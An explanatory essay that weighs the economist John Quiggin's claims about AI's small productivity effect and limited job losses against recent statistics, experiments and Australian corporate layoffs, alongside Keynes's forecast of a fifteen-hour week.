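# John Quiggin on AI, productivity, jobs and shorter working hours

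## John Quiggin and Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week

John Quiggin is an Australian economist who writes about technology, work and public policy for both economists and general readers. He is a professor at the University of Queensland, where his staff profile, *Professor John Quiggin*, lists research in decision theory, environmental economics, production economics and the theory of economic growth. His books for general readers include *Zombie Economics* and *Economics in Two Lessons*. Most of his writing on AI and work is journalism. It appears in the Guardian, on the group blog Crooked Timber, on his personal blog, which offers commentary "from a socialist and democratic viewpoint", and in a Substack newsletter that reposts his newspaper columns. The online magazine Aeon published his essay on Keynes and working hours in 2012.

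Four years after the launch of ChatGPT, Quiggin (2026) writes in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?* that AI has so far contributed very little to productivity. He also argues that companies now announcing large layoffs mostly have reasons other than AI, such as moving work overseas. Well before ChatGPT, Quiggin (2012) wrote in *Is working harder and longer really worth it?* that Australians should take some of the benefit of higher productivity as leisure and more civilised working conditions. Hoyden About Town's *Does Keynes still have the secret to happiness?* (2012) quotes the subtitle of his Aeon essay from the same year, which suggested that Keynes's fifteen-hour week "may soon be within our grasp".

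Quiggin's view of AI is in some tension with his argument for shorter hours, because if AI has produced hardly any productivity gain, it has also freed hardly any time. But the argument for shorter hours rests on many decades of technical progress, of which AI is at most the latest part, so a reader can accept either view and reject the other.

### What labour productivity measures

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation, and "measured productivity" is that figure as reported in national statistics. Labour productivity can rise because workers have more capital, such as equipment, or because technology and the organisation of work improve. *Australia's long term productivity experience* (2020), by the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic research body, attributes about two thirds of the country's gains since 1901 to better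 technology and organisation and the rest to more capital per worker.

Suppose ten people at a bakery each work 40 hours a week and together bake 4,000 loaves. That is 400 hours of work, so their productivity is 10 loaves an hour. A new oven raises it to 12.5, a gain of a quarter. The bakers can still work 400 hours and bake 5,000 loaves. If the extra thousand sell, the money can go to the bakers as higher pay, to the owner as profit, or to the customers through a price cut. Alternatively, the bakery can keep baking 4,000 loaves, which now take only 320 hours. Each baker could then work 32 hours for the same weekly wage, which would raise hourly pay by a quarter. Or, with the same gain in output per hour, the owner could keep the 40-hour week, dismiss two bakers and take their wages as profit.

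Pay does not necessarily rise as fast as productivity. In *Productivity, New Technologies, Working Time*, Greg Jericho (2026), chief economist at the Australia Institute, a think tank, compares the two in Australia. In the twenty years before 1991, productivity rose 43% and real hourly wages rose 41%. Since then, productivity has risen 56% and real hourly earnings have risen 42%. Jericho uses these figures to argue that workers cannot count on receiving the gains from AI.

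Output per hour also differs from output per person, the usual measure of living standards. Output per person equals output per hour multiplied by the average number of hours each person works. In the bakery with the 32-hour week, productivity is up by a quarter and hours are down by a fifth, so the bakery makes the same number of loaves. If a country took its whole productivity gain as free time, output per person would show no progress.

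### Keynes's essay

The British economist John Maynard Keynes published his forecast in October 1930, as the world was sliding into the Great Depression. He thought pessimists were mistaking a painful adjustment for a permanent decline. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) sets the slump aside and asks what economic life could be like a hundred years later.

Keynes reckoned that in the four thousand years before 1700, the ordinary person's standard of living in the civilised parts of the world had at best doubled, because important inventions were rare and capital did not accumulate. Then inventions and capital both began to grow, and average living standards in Europe and the United States rose about fourfold despite a much larger population. Keynes saw no reason for this to stop. He thought it safe to assume that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1%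 a year, and supposed that capital might grow by 2%. Over a century, 1% compounds to a factor of 2.7 and 2% to a factor of 7.2, which Keynes rounded up to seven and a half.

Keynes did not show how he combined these rates. Bibow (2024) points out in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, a reassessment that borrows Keynes's title, that part of any new capital merely equips a growing population, and that Keynes left open how large that part would be. Keynes predicted that living standards in the "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high in a hundred years.

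This requires only modest growth. If g is the yearly rate, fourfold growth means (1 + g)¹⁰⁰ = 4, so g is about 1.4%. Eightfold growth requires about 2.1% a year. Living standards must double every fifty years to reach the bottom of the range and every thirty-three years to reach the top.

Keynes foresaw a period of technological unemployment, the loss of jobs when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He regarded this as "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", and in the long run as a sign that mankind was solving its economic problem. His essay gives little argument that the unemployment would be temporary. Bibow observes that Keynes did not examine how people find new uses for labour or consider, as he would six years later in *The General Theory*, that a shortage of spending might keep workers idle.

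Keynes based his case for shorter hours on a distinction between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying those needs lifts them above their neighbours. He accepted that relative needs may have no limit, but thought that people could meet their absolute needs and would then prefer to spend their energies on something other than earning. The economic problem might be solved, or nearly so, within a hundred years, provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population.

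Keynes's fifteen-hour week was a way to ration work among people who no longer needed to do much of it, which is not quite the prediction people remember. He expected that people would still want some work in order to be content, out of old habit, and that they would try to share what remained as widely as possible. He wrote that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week might "put off the problem" of idleness "for a great while".

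Bibow notes that the passage opens with "for many ages to come" and concludes that Keynes never tied the fifteen-hour week to 2030. Jericho similarly reads Keynes as describing how much work would satisfy people rather than how much they would do. The wording supports both of them. But the passage follows from a supposition about life "a hundred years hence", so the usual practice of testing the forecast against 2030 is understandable. Keynes also clearly expected much more leisure by then than anyone now foresees.

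Keynes worried about what people would do with their free time. He wrote that mankind's permanent problem would be how to use its freedom from economic cares "to live wisely and agreeably and well". He feared something like a general nervous breakdown among people bred for centuries to strive. He thought the rich of his own day, who already had leisure, had mostly failed to use it well. He hoped that later generations would do better with practice, and that they would come to see the love of money for its own sake as a kind of illness. But he warned that society would need to rely on avarice for at least another hundred years because it was useful.

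To meet both halves of the forecast, output per hour would have to grow considerably faster than 2.1% a year. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, puts the average working year of British men in 1931 at 2,500 hours, or 48 a week; fifteen hours a week is 780 a year. If the same share of the population works, raising output per person fourfold on 780 hours requires output per hour to rise almost thirteenfold, and raising it eightfold requires an almost twenty-sixfold rise. Over a century that is between 2.6% and 3.3% a year, a calculation Keynes did not make in the essay.

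### The record since 1930

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts assembled the long series for Britain. The weekly figures below are the yearly figures divided by 52. They cover only men because Keynes was plainly writing about men's work.

| Year | Men's hours per year | Hours per week | Output per person (1931 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 2,500 | 48 | 100 |
| 1951 | 2,333 | 45 | 143 |
| 1971 | 2,157 | 41 | 247 |
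| 1991 | 2,044 | 39 | 377 |
| 2011 | 1,840 | 35 | 515 |
| Keynes's forecast, read as a date | 780 | 15 | 400–800 |

Keynes was right about output. Britain grew more slowly than most other rich countries but was within his forecast range by 2011, nearly two decades early. Its growth over those eighty years averaged about 2.1% a year, the rate needed to reach the top of the range. His forecast for hours was far off. Four fifths of the way through the century it covered, British men had made rather less than two fifths of the predicted cut.

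Friedman (2015) reports in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* that, until the financial crisis of 2007–09, output per person in the United States was on course to exceed nine times its 1929 level by 2029. Even after the crisis, it was on course to reach eight times that level. The workweek shortened as Keynes had predicted for the first forty years, but then levelled off. Americans in full-time work averaged 69 hours a week in 1830, 47 in 1930 and just under 39 by 1970. In 2012 they averaged 38.5 hours, the same as in 1980.

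Benjamin Friedman calls Keynes's forecast for hours roughly consistent with the hundred years before it, which seems generous. Another fall of 22 hours would have brought the American week to 25 hours by 2030, and another fall of the same proportion only to 32. To reach fifteen hours, the already steep decline had to speed up markedly. The forecast missed partly because Keynes predicted a faster fall than the trend implied, and partly because after about 1970 American hours no longer fell even as fast as the trend.

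There was no such break in Britain, where men's yearly hours fell by 14% between 1931 and 1971 and by 15% between 1971 and 2011. Some of this contrast arises because hours are measured differently. Crafts's yearly totals take account of holidays, sickness and part-time work, whereas a figure for the average workweek doesn't reflect longer holidays. British men's holidays grew from 2.2 weeks a year to 5.8 over the period.

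The Productivity Commission estimates that the average worker in Australia, Quiggin's country, now produces in one hour what took seven hours in 1901, and that income has risen almost in proportion. The Conversation's *I helped write the Productivity Commission’s 5-year productivity review* reports that Australians now work 14 fewer hours a week for a real wage six times as high. Jericho notes that the standard week in 1930 was 44 hours.

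More recent decades seem to have brought smaller gains in free time. The Productivity Commission's *Quarterly productivity bulletin* (2025) calculates that productivity growth since 1980 would have allowed Australians to work 15 hours a week less with no loss of consumption. They used about 23% of the gain to work less and took the other 77% as income. By the same analysis, the French lean strongly towards free time and the Americans towards consumption, with Australians in between. This wide variation among rich countries matters for Quiggin's argument because it means that technology alone does not determine how the gains are split.

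Keynes was too cautious by one measure. Crafts added up the hours that a 20-year-old man could expect over the rest of his life, excluding eight hours a day for sleep. Paid work would take 38.5% of those hours in 1931 and 22.8% in 2011. Time for leisure and unpaid work at home rose by 58%. Most of that increase comes in retirement, whose expected length rose from under five years to more than sixteen, mainly because men live longer.

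Keynes never made a forecast of lifetime leisure, so Crafts constructed one for comparison. He combined a fifteen-hour week with retirement at 65 and the life expectancy of 1961, which is about what experts of the 1930s thought attainable. This gives a rise of 53% in leisure and housework combined, less than the actual rise. The comparison is fair, but it depends on counting housework together with leisure. Without housework, leisure rose by about 42%, against the 56.5% that Crafts thinks Keynes would have expected. Men in 2011 did far more housework than their grandfathers, largely because many more married women had paid jobs. Keynes also did not have a free decade after 65 in mind when he wrote of three-hour shifts. Most of the extra time has come at the end of life, and the working week of people in mid-career has changed much less.

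Quiggin sees AI as a continuation of this history of useful and disruptive machines. In *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’*, Quiggin (2026) compares the alarm over AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to the awe and concern that met the first mainframe computers some seventy years ago. People then blamed "the computer" for mistakes in its programs or data. He would make AI companies and users pay for the damage agents cause, and he expects benign uses such as search, translation and coding to eliminate some jobs and create others, as new technology always has.

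## Whether AI raises measured productivity

Quiggin wrote his November 2026 column as several large Australian companies were announcing layoffs. He begins with the American economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that people could see the computer age everywhere "but in the productivity statistics", an observation economists call the Solow paradox. Computers had been around for forty years by then. Quiggin accepts that real gains followed in the 1990s, after the internet arrived, but he calls them short-lived. Four years after the launch of ChatGPT, he sees much the same pattern, with a lot of excitement and very little productivity growth. In his view, the main economic effects so far are a stock market boom and huge spending on infrastructure. Companies building datacentres now are betting on demand that has yet to appear, as companies laying fibre-optic cable did in the dotcom years.

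He also doubts that the AI companies can make much money. Quiggin says the cheap open-weight models from DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France are only a year or so behind the leading models and took a small fraction of the investment. Others can run open-weight models without paying for access because the developers publish the trained parameters. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may therefore become like email, which many people need but nobody profits from. In that case, he thinks a stock market collapse is more likely than a collapse in jobs.

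Quiggin accepts that AI saves time. In *Not so deep thoughts about Deep AI*, Quiggin (2025) described trying OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the literature and writes a report. He rated it about as good as a competent research assistant, who would need a couple of days for the same job, and he expected tools like it to raise productivity. In 2026 he complained that such savings had not added up to much across a whole economy.

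### The official figures

US output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are volatile, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the steadier figure for the year. US productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

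So "very little productivity growth" is a poor description of the United States. Quiggin's claim is easier to defend if he means growth caused by AI. The 2.2% average includes three years before ChatGPT existed, and growth has not sped up as more people have started using AI. It was 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*. There are also other explanations for the faster growth, which raise average productivity without making anyone's work more efficient. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist, points to tighter immigration policy, which has removed many workers from low-productivity industries such as construction, and to a sharp fall in temporary employment.

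Australia fits his description much better. Output per hour there grew 0.6% over the year to September 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian National Accounts* (2026). All of that growth came in the September quarter, when output per hour rose 0.9%; over the year to June it had fallen by about 0.4%. The Australian figure is not strictly comparable with the American one because it covers the whole economy, including public services whose output is hard to measure. But Australians can use the same chatbots as Americans, so the difference between 2.1% and 0.6% must come largely from other things, or from how firms use the technology. This makes it risky to infer AI's effect from any national total.

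The datacentre boom complicates the figures further, because construction counts as output even if nobody needs the building. *The AI Bubble’s Shaky Math* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) cites estimates that the boom accounted for almost all American economic growth in the first half of 2025. In Australia, private business investment was 14.2% higher in the September quarter than a year earlier, a rise that *Australian economy grew 0.3% in the September quarter* (Australian Bureau of Statistics, 2026) attributes to datacentres and energy projects. Much of the equipment was imported, so the investment added less to Australian output than the spending suggests.

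### Gains on particular tasks

The strongest evidence against Quiggin comes from experiments that compare people working with and without AI, especially in software. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of 48 studies, cites an early trial in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a set exercise 55.8% faster. Cui and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and most of the gain went to junior staff. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that senior developers who already knew their code sped up little or not at all. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in customer support, with an average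 gain of 14–15% and a gain of 34% for novices.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in a 2025 randomised trial. Experienced developers of open-source software were 19% slower with AI when working on their own projects, but believed it had made them faster. If skilled people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, there is little reason to trust surveys that ask workers how much time it saves them.

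The slowdown finding is probably out of date. METR tested the tools of early 2025, and in February 2026 it announced that it was changing the design of the experiment. Programmers can now hand whole tasks, such as finding a fault or running tests, to an agent that reads and changes files without step-by-step instructions. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), published in July, concludes that coding agents improve productivity but harm programmers' understanding. That could create extra work later, when somebody has to repair code that nobody on the team fully understands, and a short experiment would miss that extra work.

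AI is also getting cheaper quickly. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) compares two graphics chips, the kind of processor that runs AI models. A $349 chip in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, while a $299 chip in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion, so the price of a given amount of computing fell by 98%. Through 2024, better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months. As costs fall, AI becomes worth using for work that didn't justify the expense before.

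### From a task to a whole economy

A gain on one task raises national productivity only in proportion to the hours that people spend on that task. So far, many workers use AI, but for a small share of their working time. According to The Nightly, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, but in mid-2025 such use took up only 5.7% of working hours. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup survey from late 2025 in which half of workers had used AI at work and 13% used it daily. Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from 17% in a representative survey by the US Census Bureau to 88% in a survey by McKinsey, whose sample leans heavily towards large corporations. There is clearly demand for AI, but occasional use will not bring in enough revenue to pay for many datacentres.

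Suppose AI saves 25% of the time on tasks that fill 20% of working hours. It then saves 5% of all hours. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 95, so output per hour rises by about 5.3% (100/95 ≈ 1.053). If the change takes ten years, that is roughly 0.5% a year. The table shows how the gain grows if AI is used for more of the working day or saves more time.

| Share of hours affected | Time saved on those tasks | Saving in all hours | Rise in output per hour | Yearly rise over ten years |
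|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 5% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 11.1% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 25% | 2.3% |

The annual gain also depends on how quickly AI is adopted. If the change in the first row took five years, it would add 1% a year. The time people spend checking and correcting what the AI produces has to be subtracted from the time saved. Staff may also lose part of the saving to waiting or slower work. If half of the saved time in the first row were lost this way, output per hour would rise by only 2.6%.

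The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what AI could have done already. If AI saved workers a quarter of the time on everything they used it for in mid-2025, the work that took 5.7% of hours would have taken 7.6% without it, and output per hour would have been about 1.9% lower. That is a gain of about 0.7% a year since ChatGPT's launch. The assumption is generous because it counts every hour with a chatbot as productive. But even half that effect would be important, and economists could not distinguish it in the American figures with so many other things changing at once. The statistics are therefore compatible with Quiggin's view but do not establish it.

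Some forecasts are far higher than any in the table. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published scenarios in which the economy grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle compares them with the effect of broadband, which she says added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. Ten years at 15.4% would make an economy 4.2 times as large. With the same number of people working the same hours, a job that now takes an hour would have to take about fourteen minutes. Anthropic's 15.4% scenario also has 12% unemployment, so those still in work would have to be even faster.

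Growth like that would require AI to speed up invention, since doing today's office tasks faster could hardly produce it. Baily and colleagues think this is possible, and compare generative AI to the microscope, which made research more productive. They cite rising numbers of AI patents and scientists' heavy use of chatbots. These are signs of activity, but they do not measure how much more researchers discover.

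### How long the gains might take

New technologies have often taken decades to affect productivity. The IMF (2025) recounts Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power brought substantial gains in Britain only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy. Brad DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, retells the economist Paul David's history of the electric dynamo. Inventors developed it in the 1870s, but American factories needed nearly half a century to reorganise around it, with new layouts, skills and ways of doing business.

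Baily and colleagues expect AI to require similar changes. Companies may have to open their data to every department, form teams that cut across old divisions, and move employees away from routine writing. A law office gains little from drafting a contract in a minute if the draft waits a week for a partner to read it. Firms that have been digital from the start will probably adapt first. The basic inventions behind modern computing existed by the end of the 1940s, and productivity surged about fifty years later.

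Quiggin's example supports his opponents as much as it supports him. Solow was right in 1987 that computers weren't showing up in the productivity statistics, but the gains appeared within about a decade. By that standard, four years is far too soon to conclude anything from a lack of growth.

Quiggin is right that the surge did not last. American output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s before growth petered out, according to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). Paul Krugman likewise writes of an "IT disappointment" and asks whether the payoff lasted only ten years. But the economy keeps the gains from a surge after growth slows. Ten years of growth at 3% a year leave output per hour about 16% higher than ten years at 1.5%.

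The appeal to history has a weakness too, because it can excuse any lack of results for half a century. A long delay also doesn't guarantee eventual gains. Baily and colleagues conclude that AI will bring a noteworthy increase in productivity, but they allow a wide range for its size and timing. They also suggest that earlier digital technology, including older kinds of machine learning, may be contributing less to growth than it used to. Generative AI could then add substantially to growth while the headline figure stayed at about 2%, because it would first have to make up for that decline.

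### Profit, usefulness and productivity

The comparison with email concerns profit, which is separate from how useful AI is and how much output it adds per hour. Quiggin's column moves quickly between the three.

If competitors can match an AI company's model within a year or so, they will push the price down, and most of the benefit will go to users. Quiggin argued in 2025 that DeepSeek had already shown this by charging much less than ChatGPT for an adequate substitute. DeLong (2025) also expects the value to users to rise fast, while profits move from model makers to businesses with trusted data and reliable service.

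Email is an imperfect comparison because an extra message costs almost nothing to send, while every answer from a language model uses computing power that somebody has to pay for. Providers are unlikely to give AI away as freely as email. But a company can cover its running costs for years without earning back what it spent on datacentres, which is enough to support Quiggin's warning to investors.

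Useful technology raises measured productivity only in some cases. If email helps an insurance office settle more claims in an hour, the extra claims count as output. But when a family uses email to exchange photographs for free, the family is better off and the statistics don't change. The same is true when a chatbot explains a child's homework.

Low profits are compatible with high productivity. Coyle observes that in the mid-nineteenth century people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light, and by the late twentieth they had to work less than half a second. Electricity generation now makes up only about 2% of British GDP, though almost everything else depends on it. If AI follows the same course, the companies that sell it could end up as a small part of an economy they helped to transform.

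A crash in AI shares would be poor evidence that AI had failed to raise productivity. The dotcom crash hurt investors, but Advisor Perspectives points out that productivity rose anyway and that the fibre-optic cable laid during the boom still works today. Datacentres may have less lasting value, because their chips will lose value much sooner than buried cable if computing power keeps getting cheaper by about a fifth each year, as it did between 2007 and 2024.

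The stock market warning deserves to be taken seriously. Jericho argues that current investment levels can be profitable only if AI replaces labour, because helping existing employees would not earn enough. Rising share prices have also led to further rises. When an AI developer's value rises, technology companies that own part of it can record the paper gain as income, which raises their earnings and then their share prices. The technology blog DSHR (2026) warns that the same accounting would deepen a fall. It puts OpenAI's last valuation at around $750 billion and reports that the company postponed a stock market listing it had hoped would value it at $1 trillion or more.

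Quiggin's timing has been less convincing. In May 2025 he thought the boom would probably collapse, and wrote that the likely collapse was already putting an end to forecasts of a massive rise in datacentres' electricity demand. Eighteen months later, construction continues. By Jericho's figures, the annual value of AI-related construction started by Australian companies has risen by 500% in two years.

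## Whether AI is taking jobs

People can lose their jobs to AI long before it noticeably raises national productivity, because the losses may be concentrated in a few firms or occupations. Quiggin's view of AI and jobs has hardly changed since before chatbots became popular. He expects new technology to eliminate some jobs and change many others, but too slowly to cause mass unemployment.

### Drivers and the pace of change

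In *Jobs, robots and self-driving vehicles* (January 2017), Quiggin considered what would happen to people who drive for a living. He pointed out that labour-saving technology has been spreading since the late eighteenth century, and that unemployment has risen and fallen in that time without any obvious trend or apparent link to particular inventions. But he also wrote that automation had caused widespread distress in many cases over those 250 years, even though living standards generally rose.

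Quiggin thought that within about ten years driverless vehicles would probably be as cheap as ordinary ones and safer than the average driver. Sales of human-driven vehicles would take another ten years to fall to low levels, and the last ones sold would stay on the road for ten or twenty years more. He therefore expected transport jobs to decline by 2–3% a year once the change began, which would halve them in 24 to 36 years. He cited online shopping as a precedent because retail employment was still growing after nearly fifteen years in which online shopping had been a major phenomenon.

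One of his readers applied this to the United States. If the country had 3 million transport workers and lost half those jobs over 24 years, about 5,200 jobs would go each month, few enough to pass unnoticed among ordinary resignations and retirements. If a driving career lasts forty years, roughly 2.5% of drivers retire each year, so employers could achieve nearly all of the decline without dismissing anyone. The decline would instead hurt young people who would otherwise have become drivers, and they would not be counted in layoff announcements.

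Almost ten years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but people still drive nearly all lorries, buses and delivery vans. Quiggin was right to expect a slow change. However, his timetable depends on how long vehicles last, which doesn't affect office work. An AI company can give all its customers a better model on the same day. Organisations still need time to rearrange their work, but there is little reason to think office jobs would decline at the 2–3% a year he estimated for drivers.

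Warnings of mass unemployment have a poor record. In 1964 a group of American academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, arguing that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes. Two years later, American unemployment was below 4%. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne put 47% of American jobs at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating which jobs machines could technically do, but many people wrongly took this as a forecast of how many workers employers would dismiss. Ten years later, more Americans had jobs than ever before.

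### A test of automatic writing

Quiggin turned to office work in October 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT launched. In *AI is coming for bullsh\*t jobs* (2022), which he posted on Crooked Timber as "John Q", he tried out Jasper, a program that wrote advertising copy and blog posts. The title refers to the anthropologist David Graeber's term for jobs that even the people doing them consider pointless.

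The AI writing program Jasper needed a couple of prompts and a couple of minutes to write a passage promoting the University of Queensland. Quiggin predicted that rewriting a press release as a newspaper story would take a few minutes instead of an hour or so. He expected similar savings in administration, where many middle managers write similar-sounding memos and reports to justify decisions. He did not expect mass unemployment any time soon, since writers would still have to give the program the right prompts and touch up the results.

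The passage placed the university 28th in the world and first in Australia in the 2019 Shanghai Ranking. Quiggin found the number a bit suspicious but assumed that some definition would justify it. A reader checked and found that the university had ranked 54th, and second in Australia. Quiggin also reported that Jasper had written him a CV with visiting professorships at Harvard and MIT, a nonexistent book and a new wife. Another reader doubted that an organisation would save much time if somebody had to correct every draft before publication. That objection has weakened as the tools have improved, and by 2025 Quiggin was comparing Deep Research to a competent research assistant.

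Other readers objected to what Quiggin wrote about managers. One argued that memos are a small part of a manager's job, which is mostly getting people to work together, and that this requires understanding both the work and the people. Another suggested that the title should have said "tasks" rather than "jobs".

The distinction is sound, but jobs are less safe than it might suggest. If five managers each spend a fifth of the week on memos and a program takes over all the memos, four managers can do everything else. The fifth manager keeps a job only if the firm has more work for managers. For some employees, one task is nearly the whole job. Startup Daily's *Generating your AI grave?* reports that Canva cut ten technical writers after directing them to use AI. That is a small number, but they did the sort of routine writing that Quiggin had in mind.

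### Layoffs at four Australian firms

Quiggin's November 2026 column asks whether recent cuts at four companies mean that the "job apocalypse" has arrived.

| Company | Announced | Jobs affected | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Australia Bank (NAB) | October 2026 | Up to 2,500, about 6% of staff | Duplication, competition and a weaker economy |
| Qantas, airline | November 2026 | About 850, or 3% of Australian staff | Outsourcing, followed by automation |
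| Canva, design software | November 2026 | 1,271, or 22% of staff, including transfers and changed roles | Slower growth and a need for smaller teams |
| Atlassian, workplace software | March 2026 | About 1,600, or 10% of staff | Paying for AI and sales; needing fewer people in some areas |

Quiggin sees no reason to doubt NAB's denial that AI played a role in its job cuts. He says the bank has announced a mass sacking in most years since 2010 and that its total staff has not changed. According to Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026), executives refused to tell the union on the day of the announcement whether AI was the cause. The chief executive, Andrew Irvine, later said that AI did not drive the changes, as EconoTimes' *NAB, Qantas, Canva and Atlassian Announce Workforce Changes* (2026) reports. Eleven days before the cuts, the bank's head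 of technology and AI had likewise told a parliamentary inquiry that NAB had not lost any employees to AI so far, but he added that this would "only go so far".

NAB often cuts jobs. It cut 410 in 2025, according to *As thousands of bank staff found out this week*. But the 2026 round is unusually large. Information Age puts its cost at around $300 million, compared with about $80 million for restructuring in each of the previous two years. A steady total also doesn't show why particular people lost their jobs or where the bank is hiring. The union says about 180 of the roles are moving to Vietnam and India.

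Irvine's own comparison gives Quiggin better support, because it indicates that a bank can automate whole occupations without reducing its total staff. In a speech quoted in The New Daily's *How NAB workers found out about layoffs* (2026), he said NAB employs more people now than when it had thousands of tellers and clerks and large typing pools.

Qantas is outsourcing about 850 corporate jobs to the consulting firm Accenture, which will do most of the work in India. The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026) reports that the airline's chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, blamed the pace of AI, while the union accused Qantas of using AI as an excuse. Quiggin agrees with the union and calls the move simple offshoring. He asks why the company would bother to dismiss its staff early and set up an operation overseas if AI will soon do the work.

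Offshoring may be a step towards automation. Accenture can develop the necessary software once and use it for many clients, and a contractor has to standardise and document the work before automating it. Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026) describes this sequence, with the partnership modernising the airline's systems and data, Accenture taking over services, and automation and AI transforming them further over time.

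Even so, Quiggin is right about the jobs that Australians are losing now, because people in India will do most of that work. If AI replaces those people later, the job losses will be in India. Qantas has also given its staff reason to doubt its explanations. According to Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026), the union says the airline told it earlier in the year that it had no plan to offshore any jobs.

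Quiggin considers Canva the most vulnerable company. It charges a subscription for easy design software, and anyone who wants a poster can now get one from a chatbot in seconds. The result may be "AI slop", he writes, but many people will settle for it. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company*, reports that Canva is also under pressure from the cost of the AI features its users now demand.

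Stan (2026), in *‘The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history’*, reports that Canva cut its forecast for revenue growth in 2026 from 30% to 20%. The company still expects to grow, but it had staffed itself for faster growth. Its employees can therefore lose their jobs because of AI even if AI does not take over their tasks. Customers who cancel a subscription will spend the money on something else, which creates work elsewhere, though not necessarily for the people Canva lets go.

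Quiggin thinks Atlassian's software is harder to replace, because it manages projects and holds data for whole organisations. Melbourne Institute's *Atlassian hits the AI wall* disagrees. It notes that the share price had fallen by around 80% from its peak, and infers that investors expect clients to build similar products with AI. Clients were not leaving in large numbers at the time, and Atlassian (2026) reported in its staff announcement that cloud software revenue had grown by more than 25%. But the share price reflects guesses about later years, so Quiggin could still be wrong.

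His column overlooks more direct evidence in the same announcement. Atlassian told its staff that its approach was not to replace people with AI, but that it would be disingenuous to pretend AI does not change the number of roles it needs in certain areas. Of the four companies, Atlassian comes closest to saying that AI lets it manage with fewer people. It also said the cuts would help pay for investment in AI, which is a different reason, because a company can dismiss people to fund AI that does not yet do their work.

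### What layoff announcements can show

A announcement of job cuts shows how many jobs a company plans to cut and roughly when, but it is much weaker evidence of why, because managers choose their explanations with investors, unions and remaining staff in mind. Software companies may want investors to think they are ahead in AI, while a bank has reason to play down AI's role in the cuts. Neely (2026), in *NAB's AI strategy is "just behind". The hard part is the people*, points out that NAB needs its staff to adopt AI tools, and that staff draw their own conclusions when a company announces an AI plan and job cuts together.

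Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that AI was also displacing some workers. Business Chief's *Atlassian's CEO Announces 1,600 Job Cuts Amid AI Growth* quotes him and also reports that the payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs, 40% of its staff, and gave AI as a reason. Company assurances aren't reliable either. Capital Brief's *Slack attack* reports that a Canva spokesperson had earlier said the company had no plans for layoffs.

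The four announcements cover about 6,200 jobs, or around 0.04% of Australian employment. This overstates the Australian losses, because Canva and Atlassian have many employees abroad and some of the people at Canva will only move or change roles. EconoTimes reports that Australian employment rose by 168,300, or 1.2%, over the year to September 2026. This increase doesn't show what would have happened without AI, but it easily rules out a jobs apocalypse so far.

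### The case for mass job loss

Many people who expect mass job loss agree that it has not happened yet. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Halving those jobs in five years would mean losing about 13% of them a year, which is roughly five times the rate Quiggin expected for drivers and too fast for retirements to absorb.

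The argument from history also depends on there being other work that machines cannot do. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories, and when machines took over factory work, people moved to offices. University of Sydney (2026) argues that AI breaks this pattern because it does cognitive work, such as drafting legal documents and writing code, in many industries at once. If AI can do most mental work, it can probably do most of the new mental jobs too. A sacked accountant who retrained as an analyst would again be competing with AI.

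Economists often reply that people will keep a comparative advantage in something. As long as computing power is limited, it makes sense to use it where machines are furthest ahead and leave the rest to people. This is correct, but the work left to people could pay too little to live on. If AI can write a report for $5 that takes a person ten hours, no employer would pay a person more than $5 for it, which is 50 cents an hour. One of Quiggin's readers, an architect, had a related worry in 2022, that AI would always be available to replace professionals who asked for too much money.

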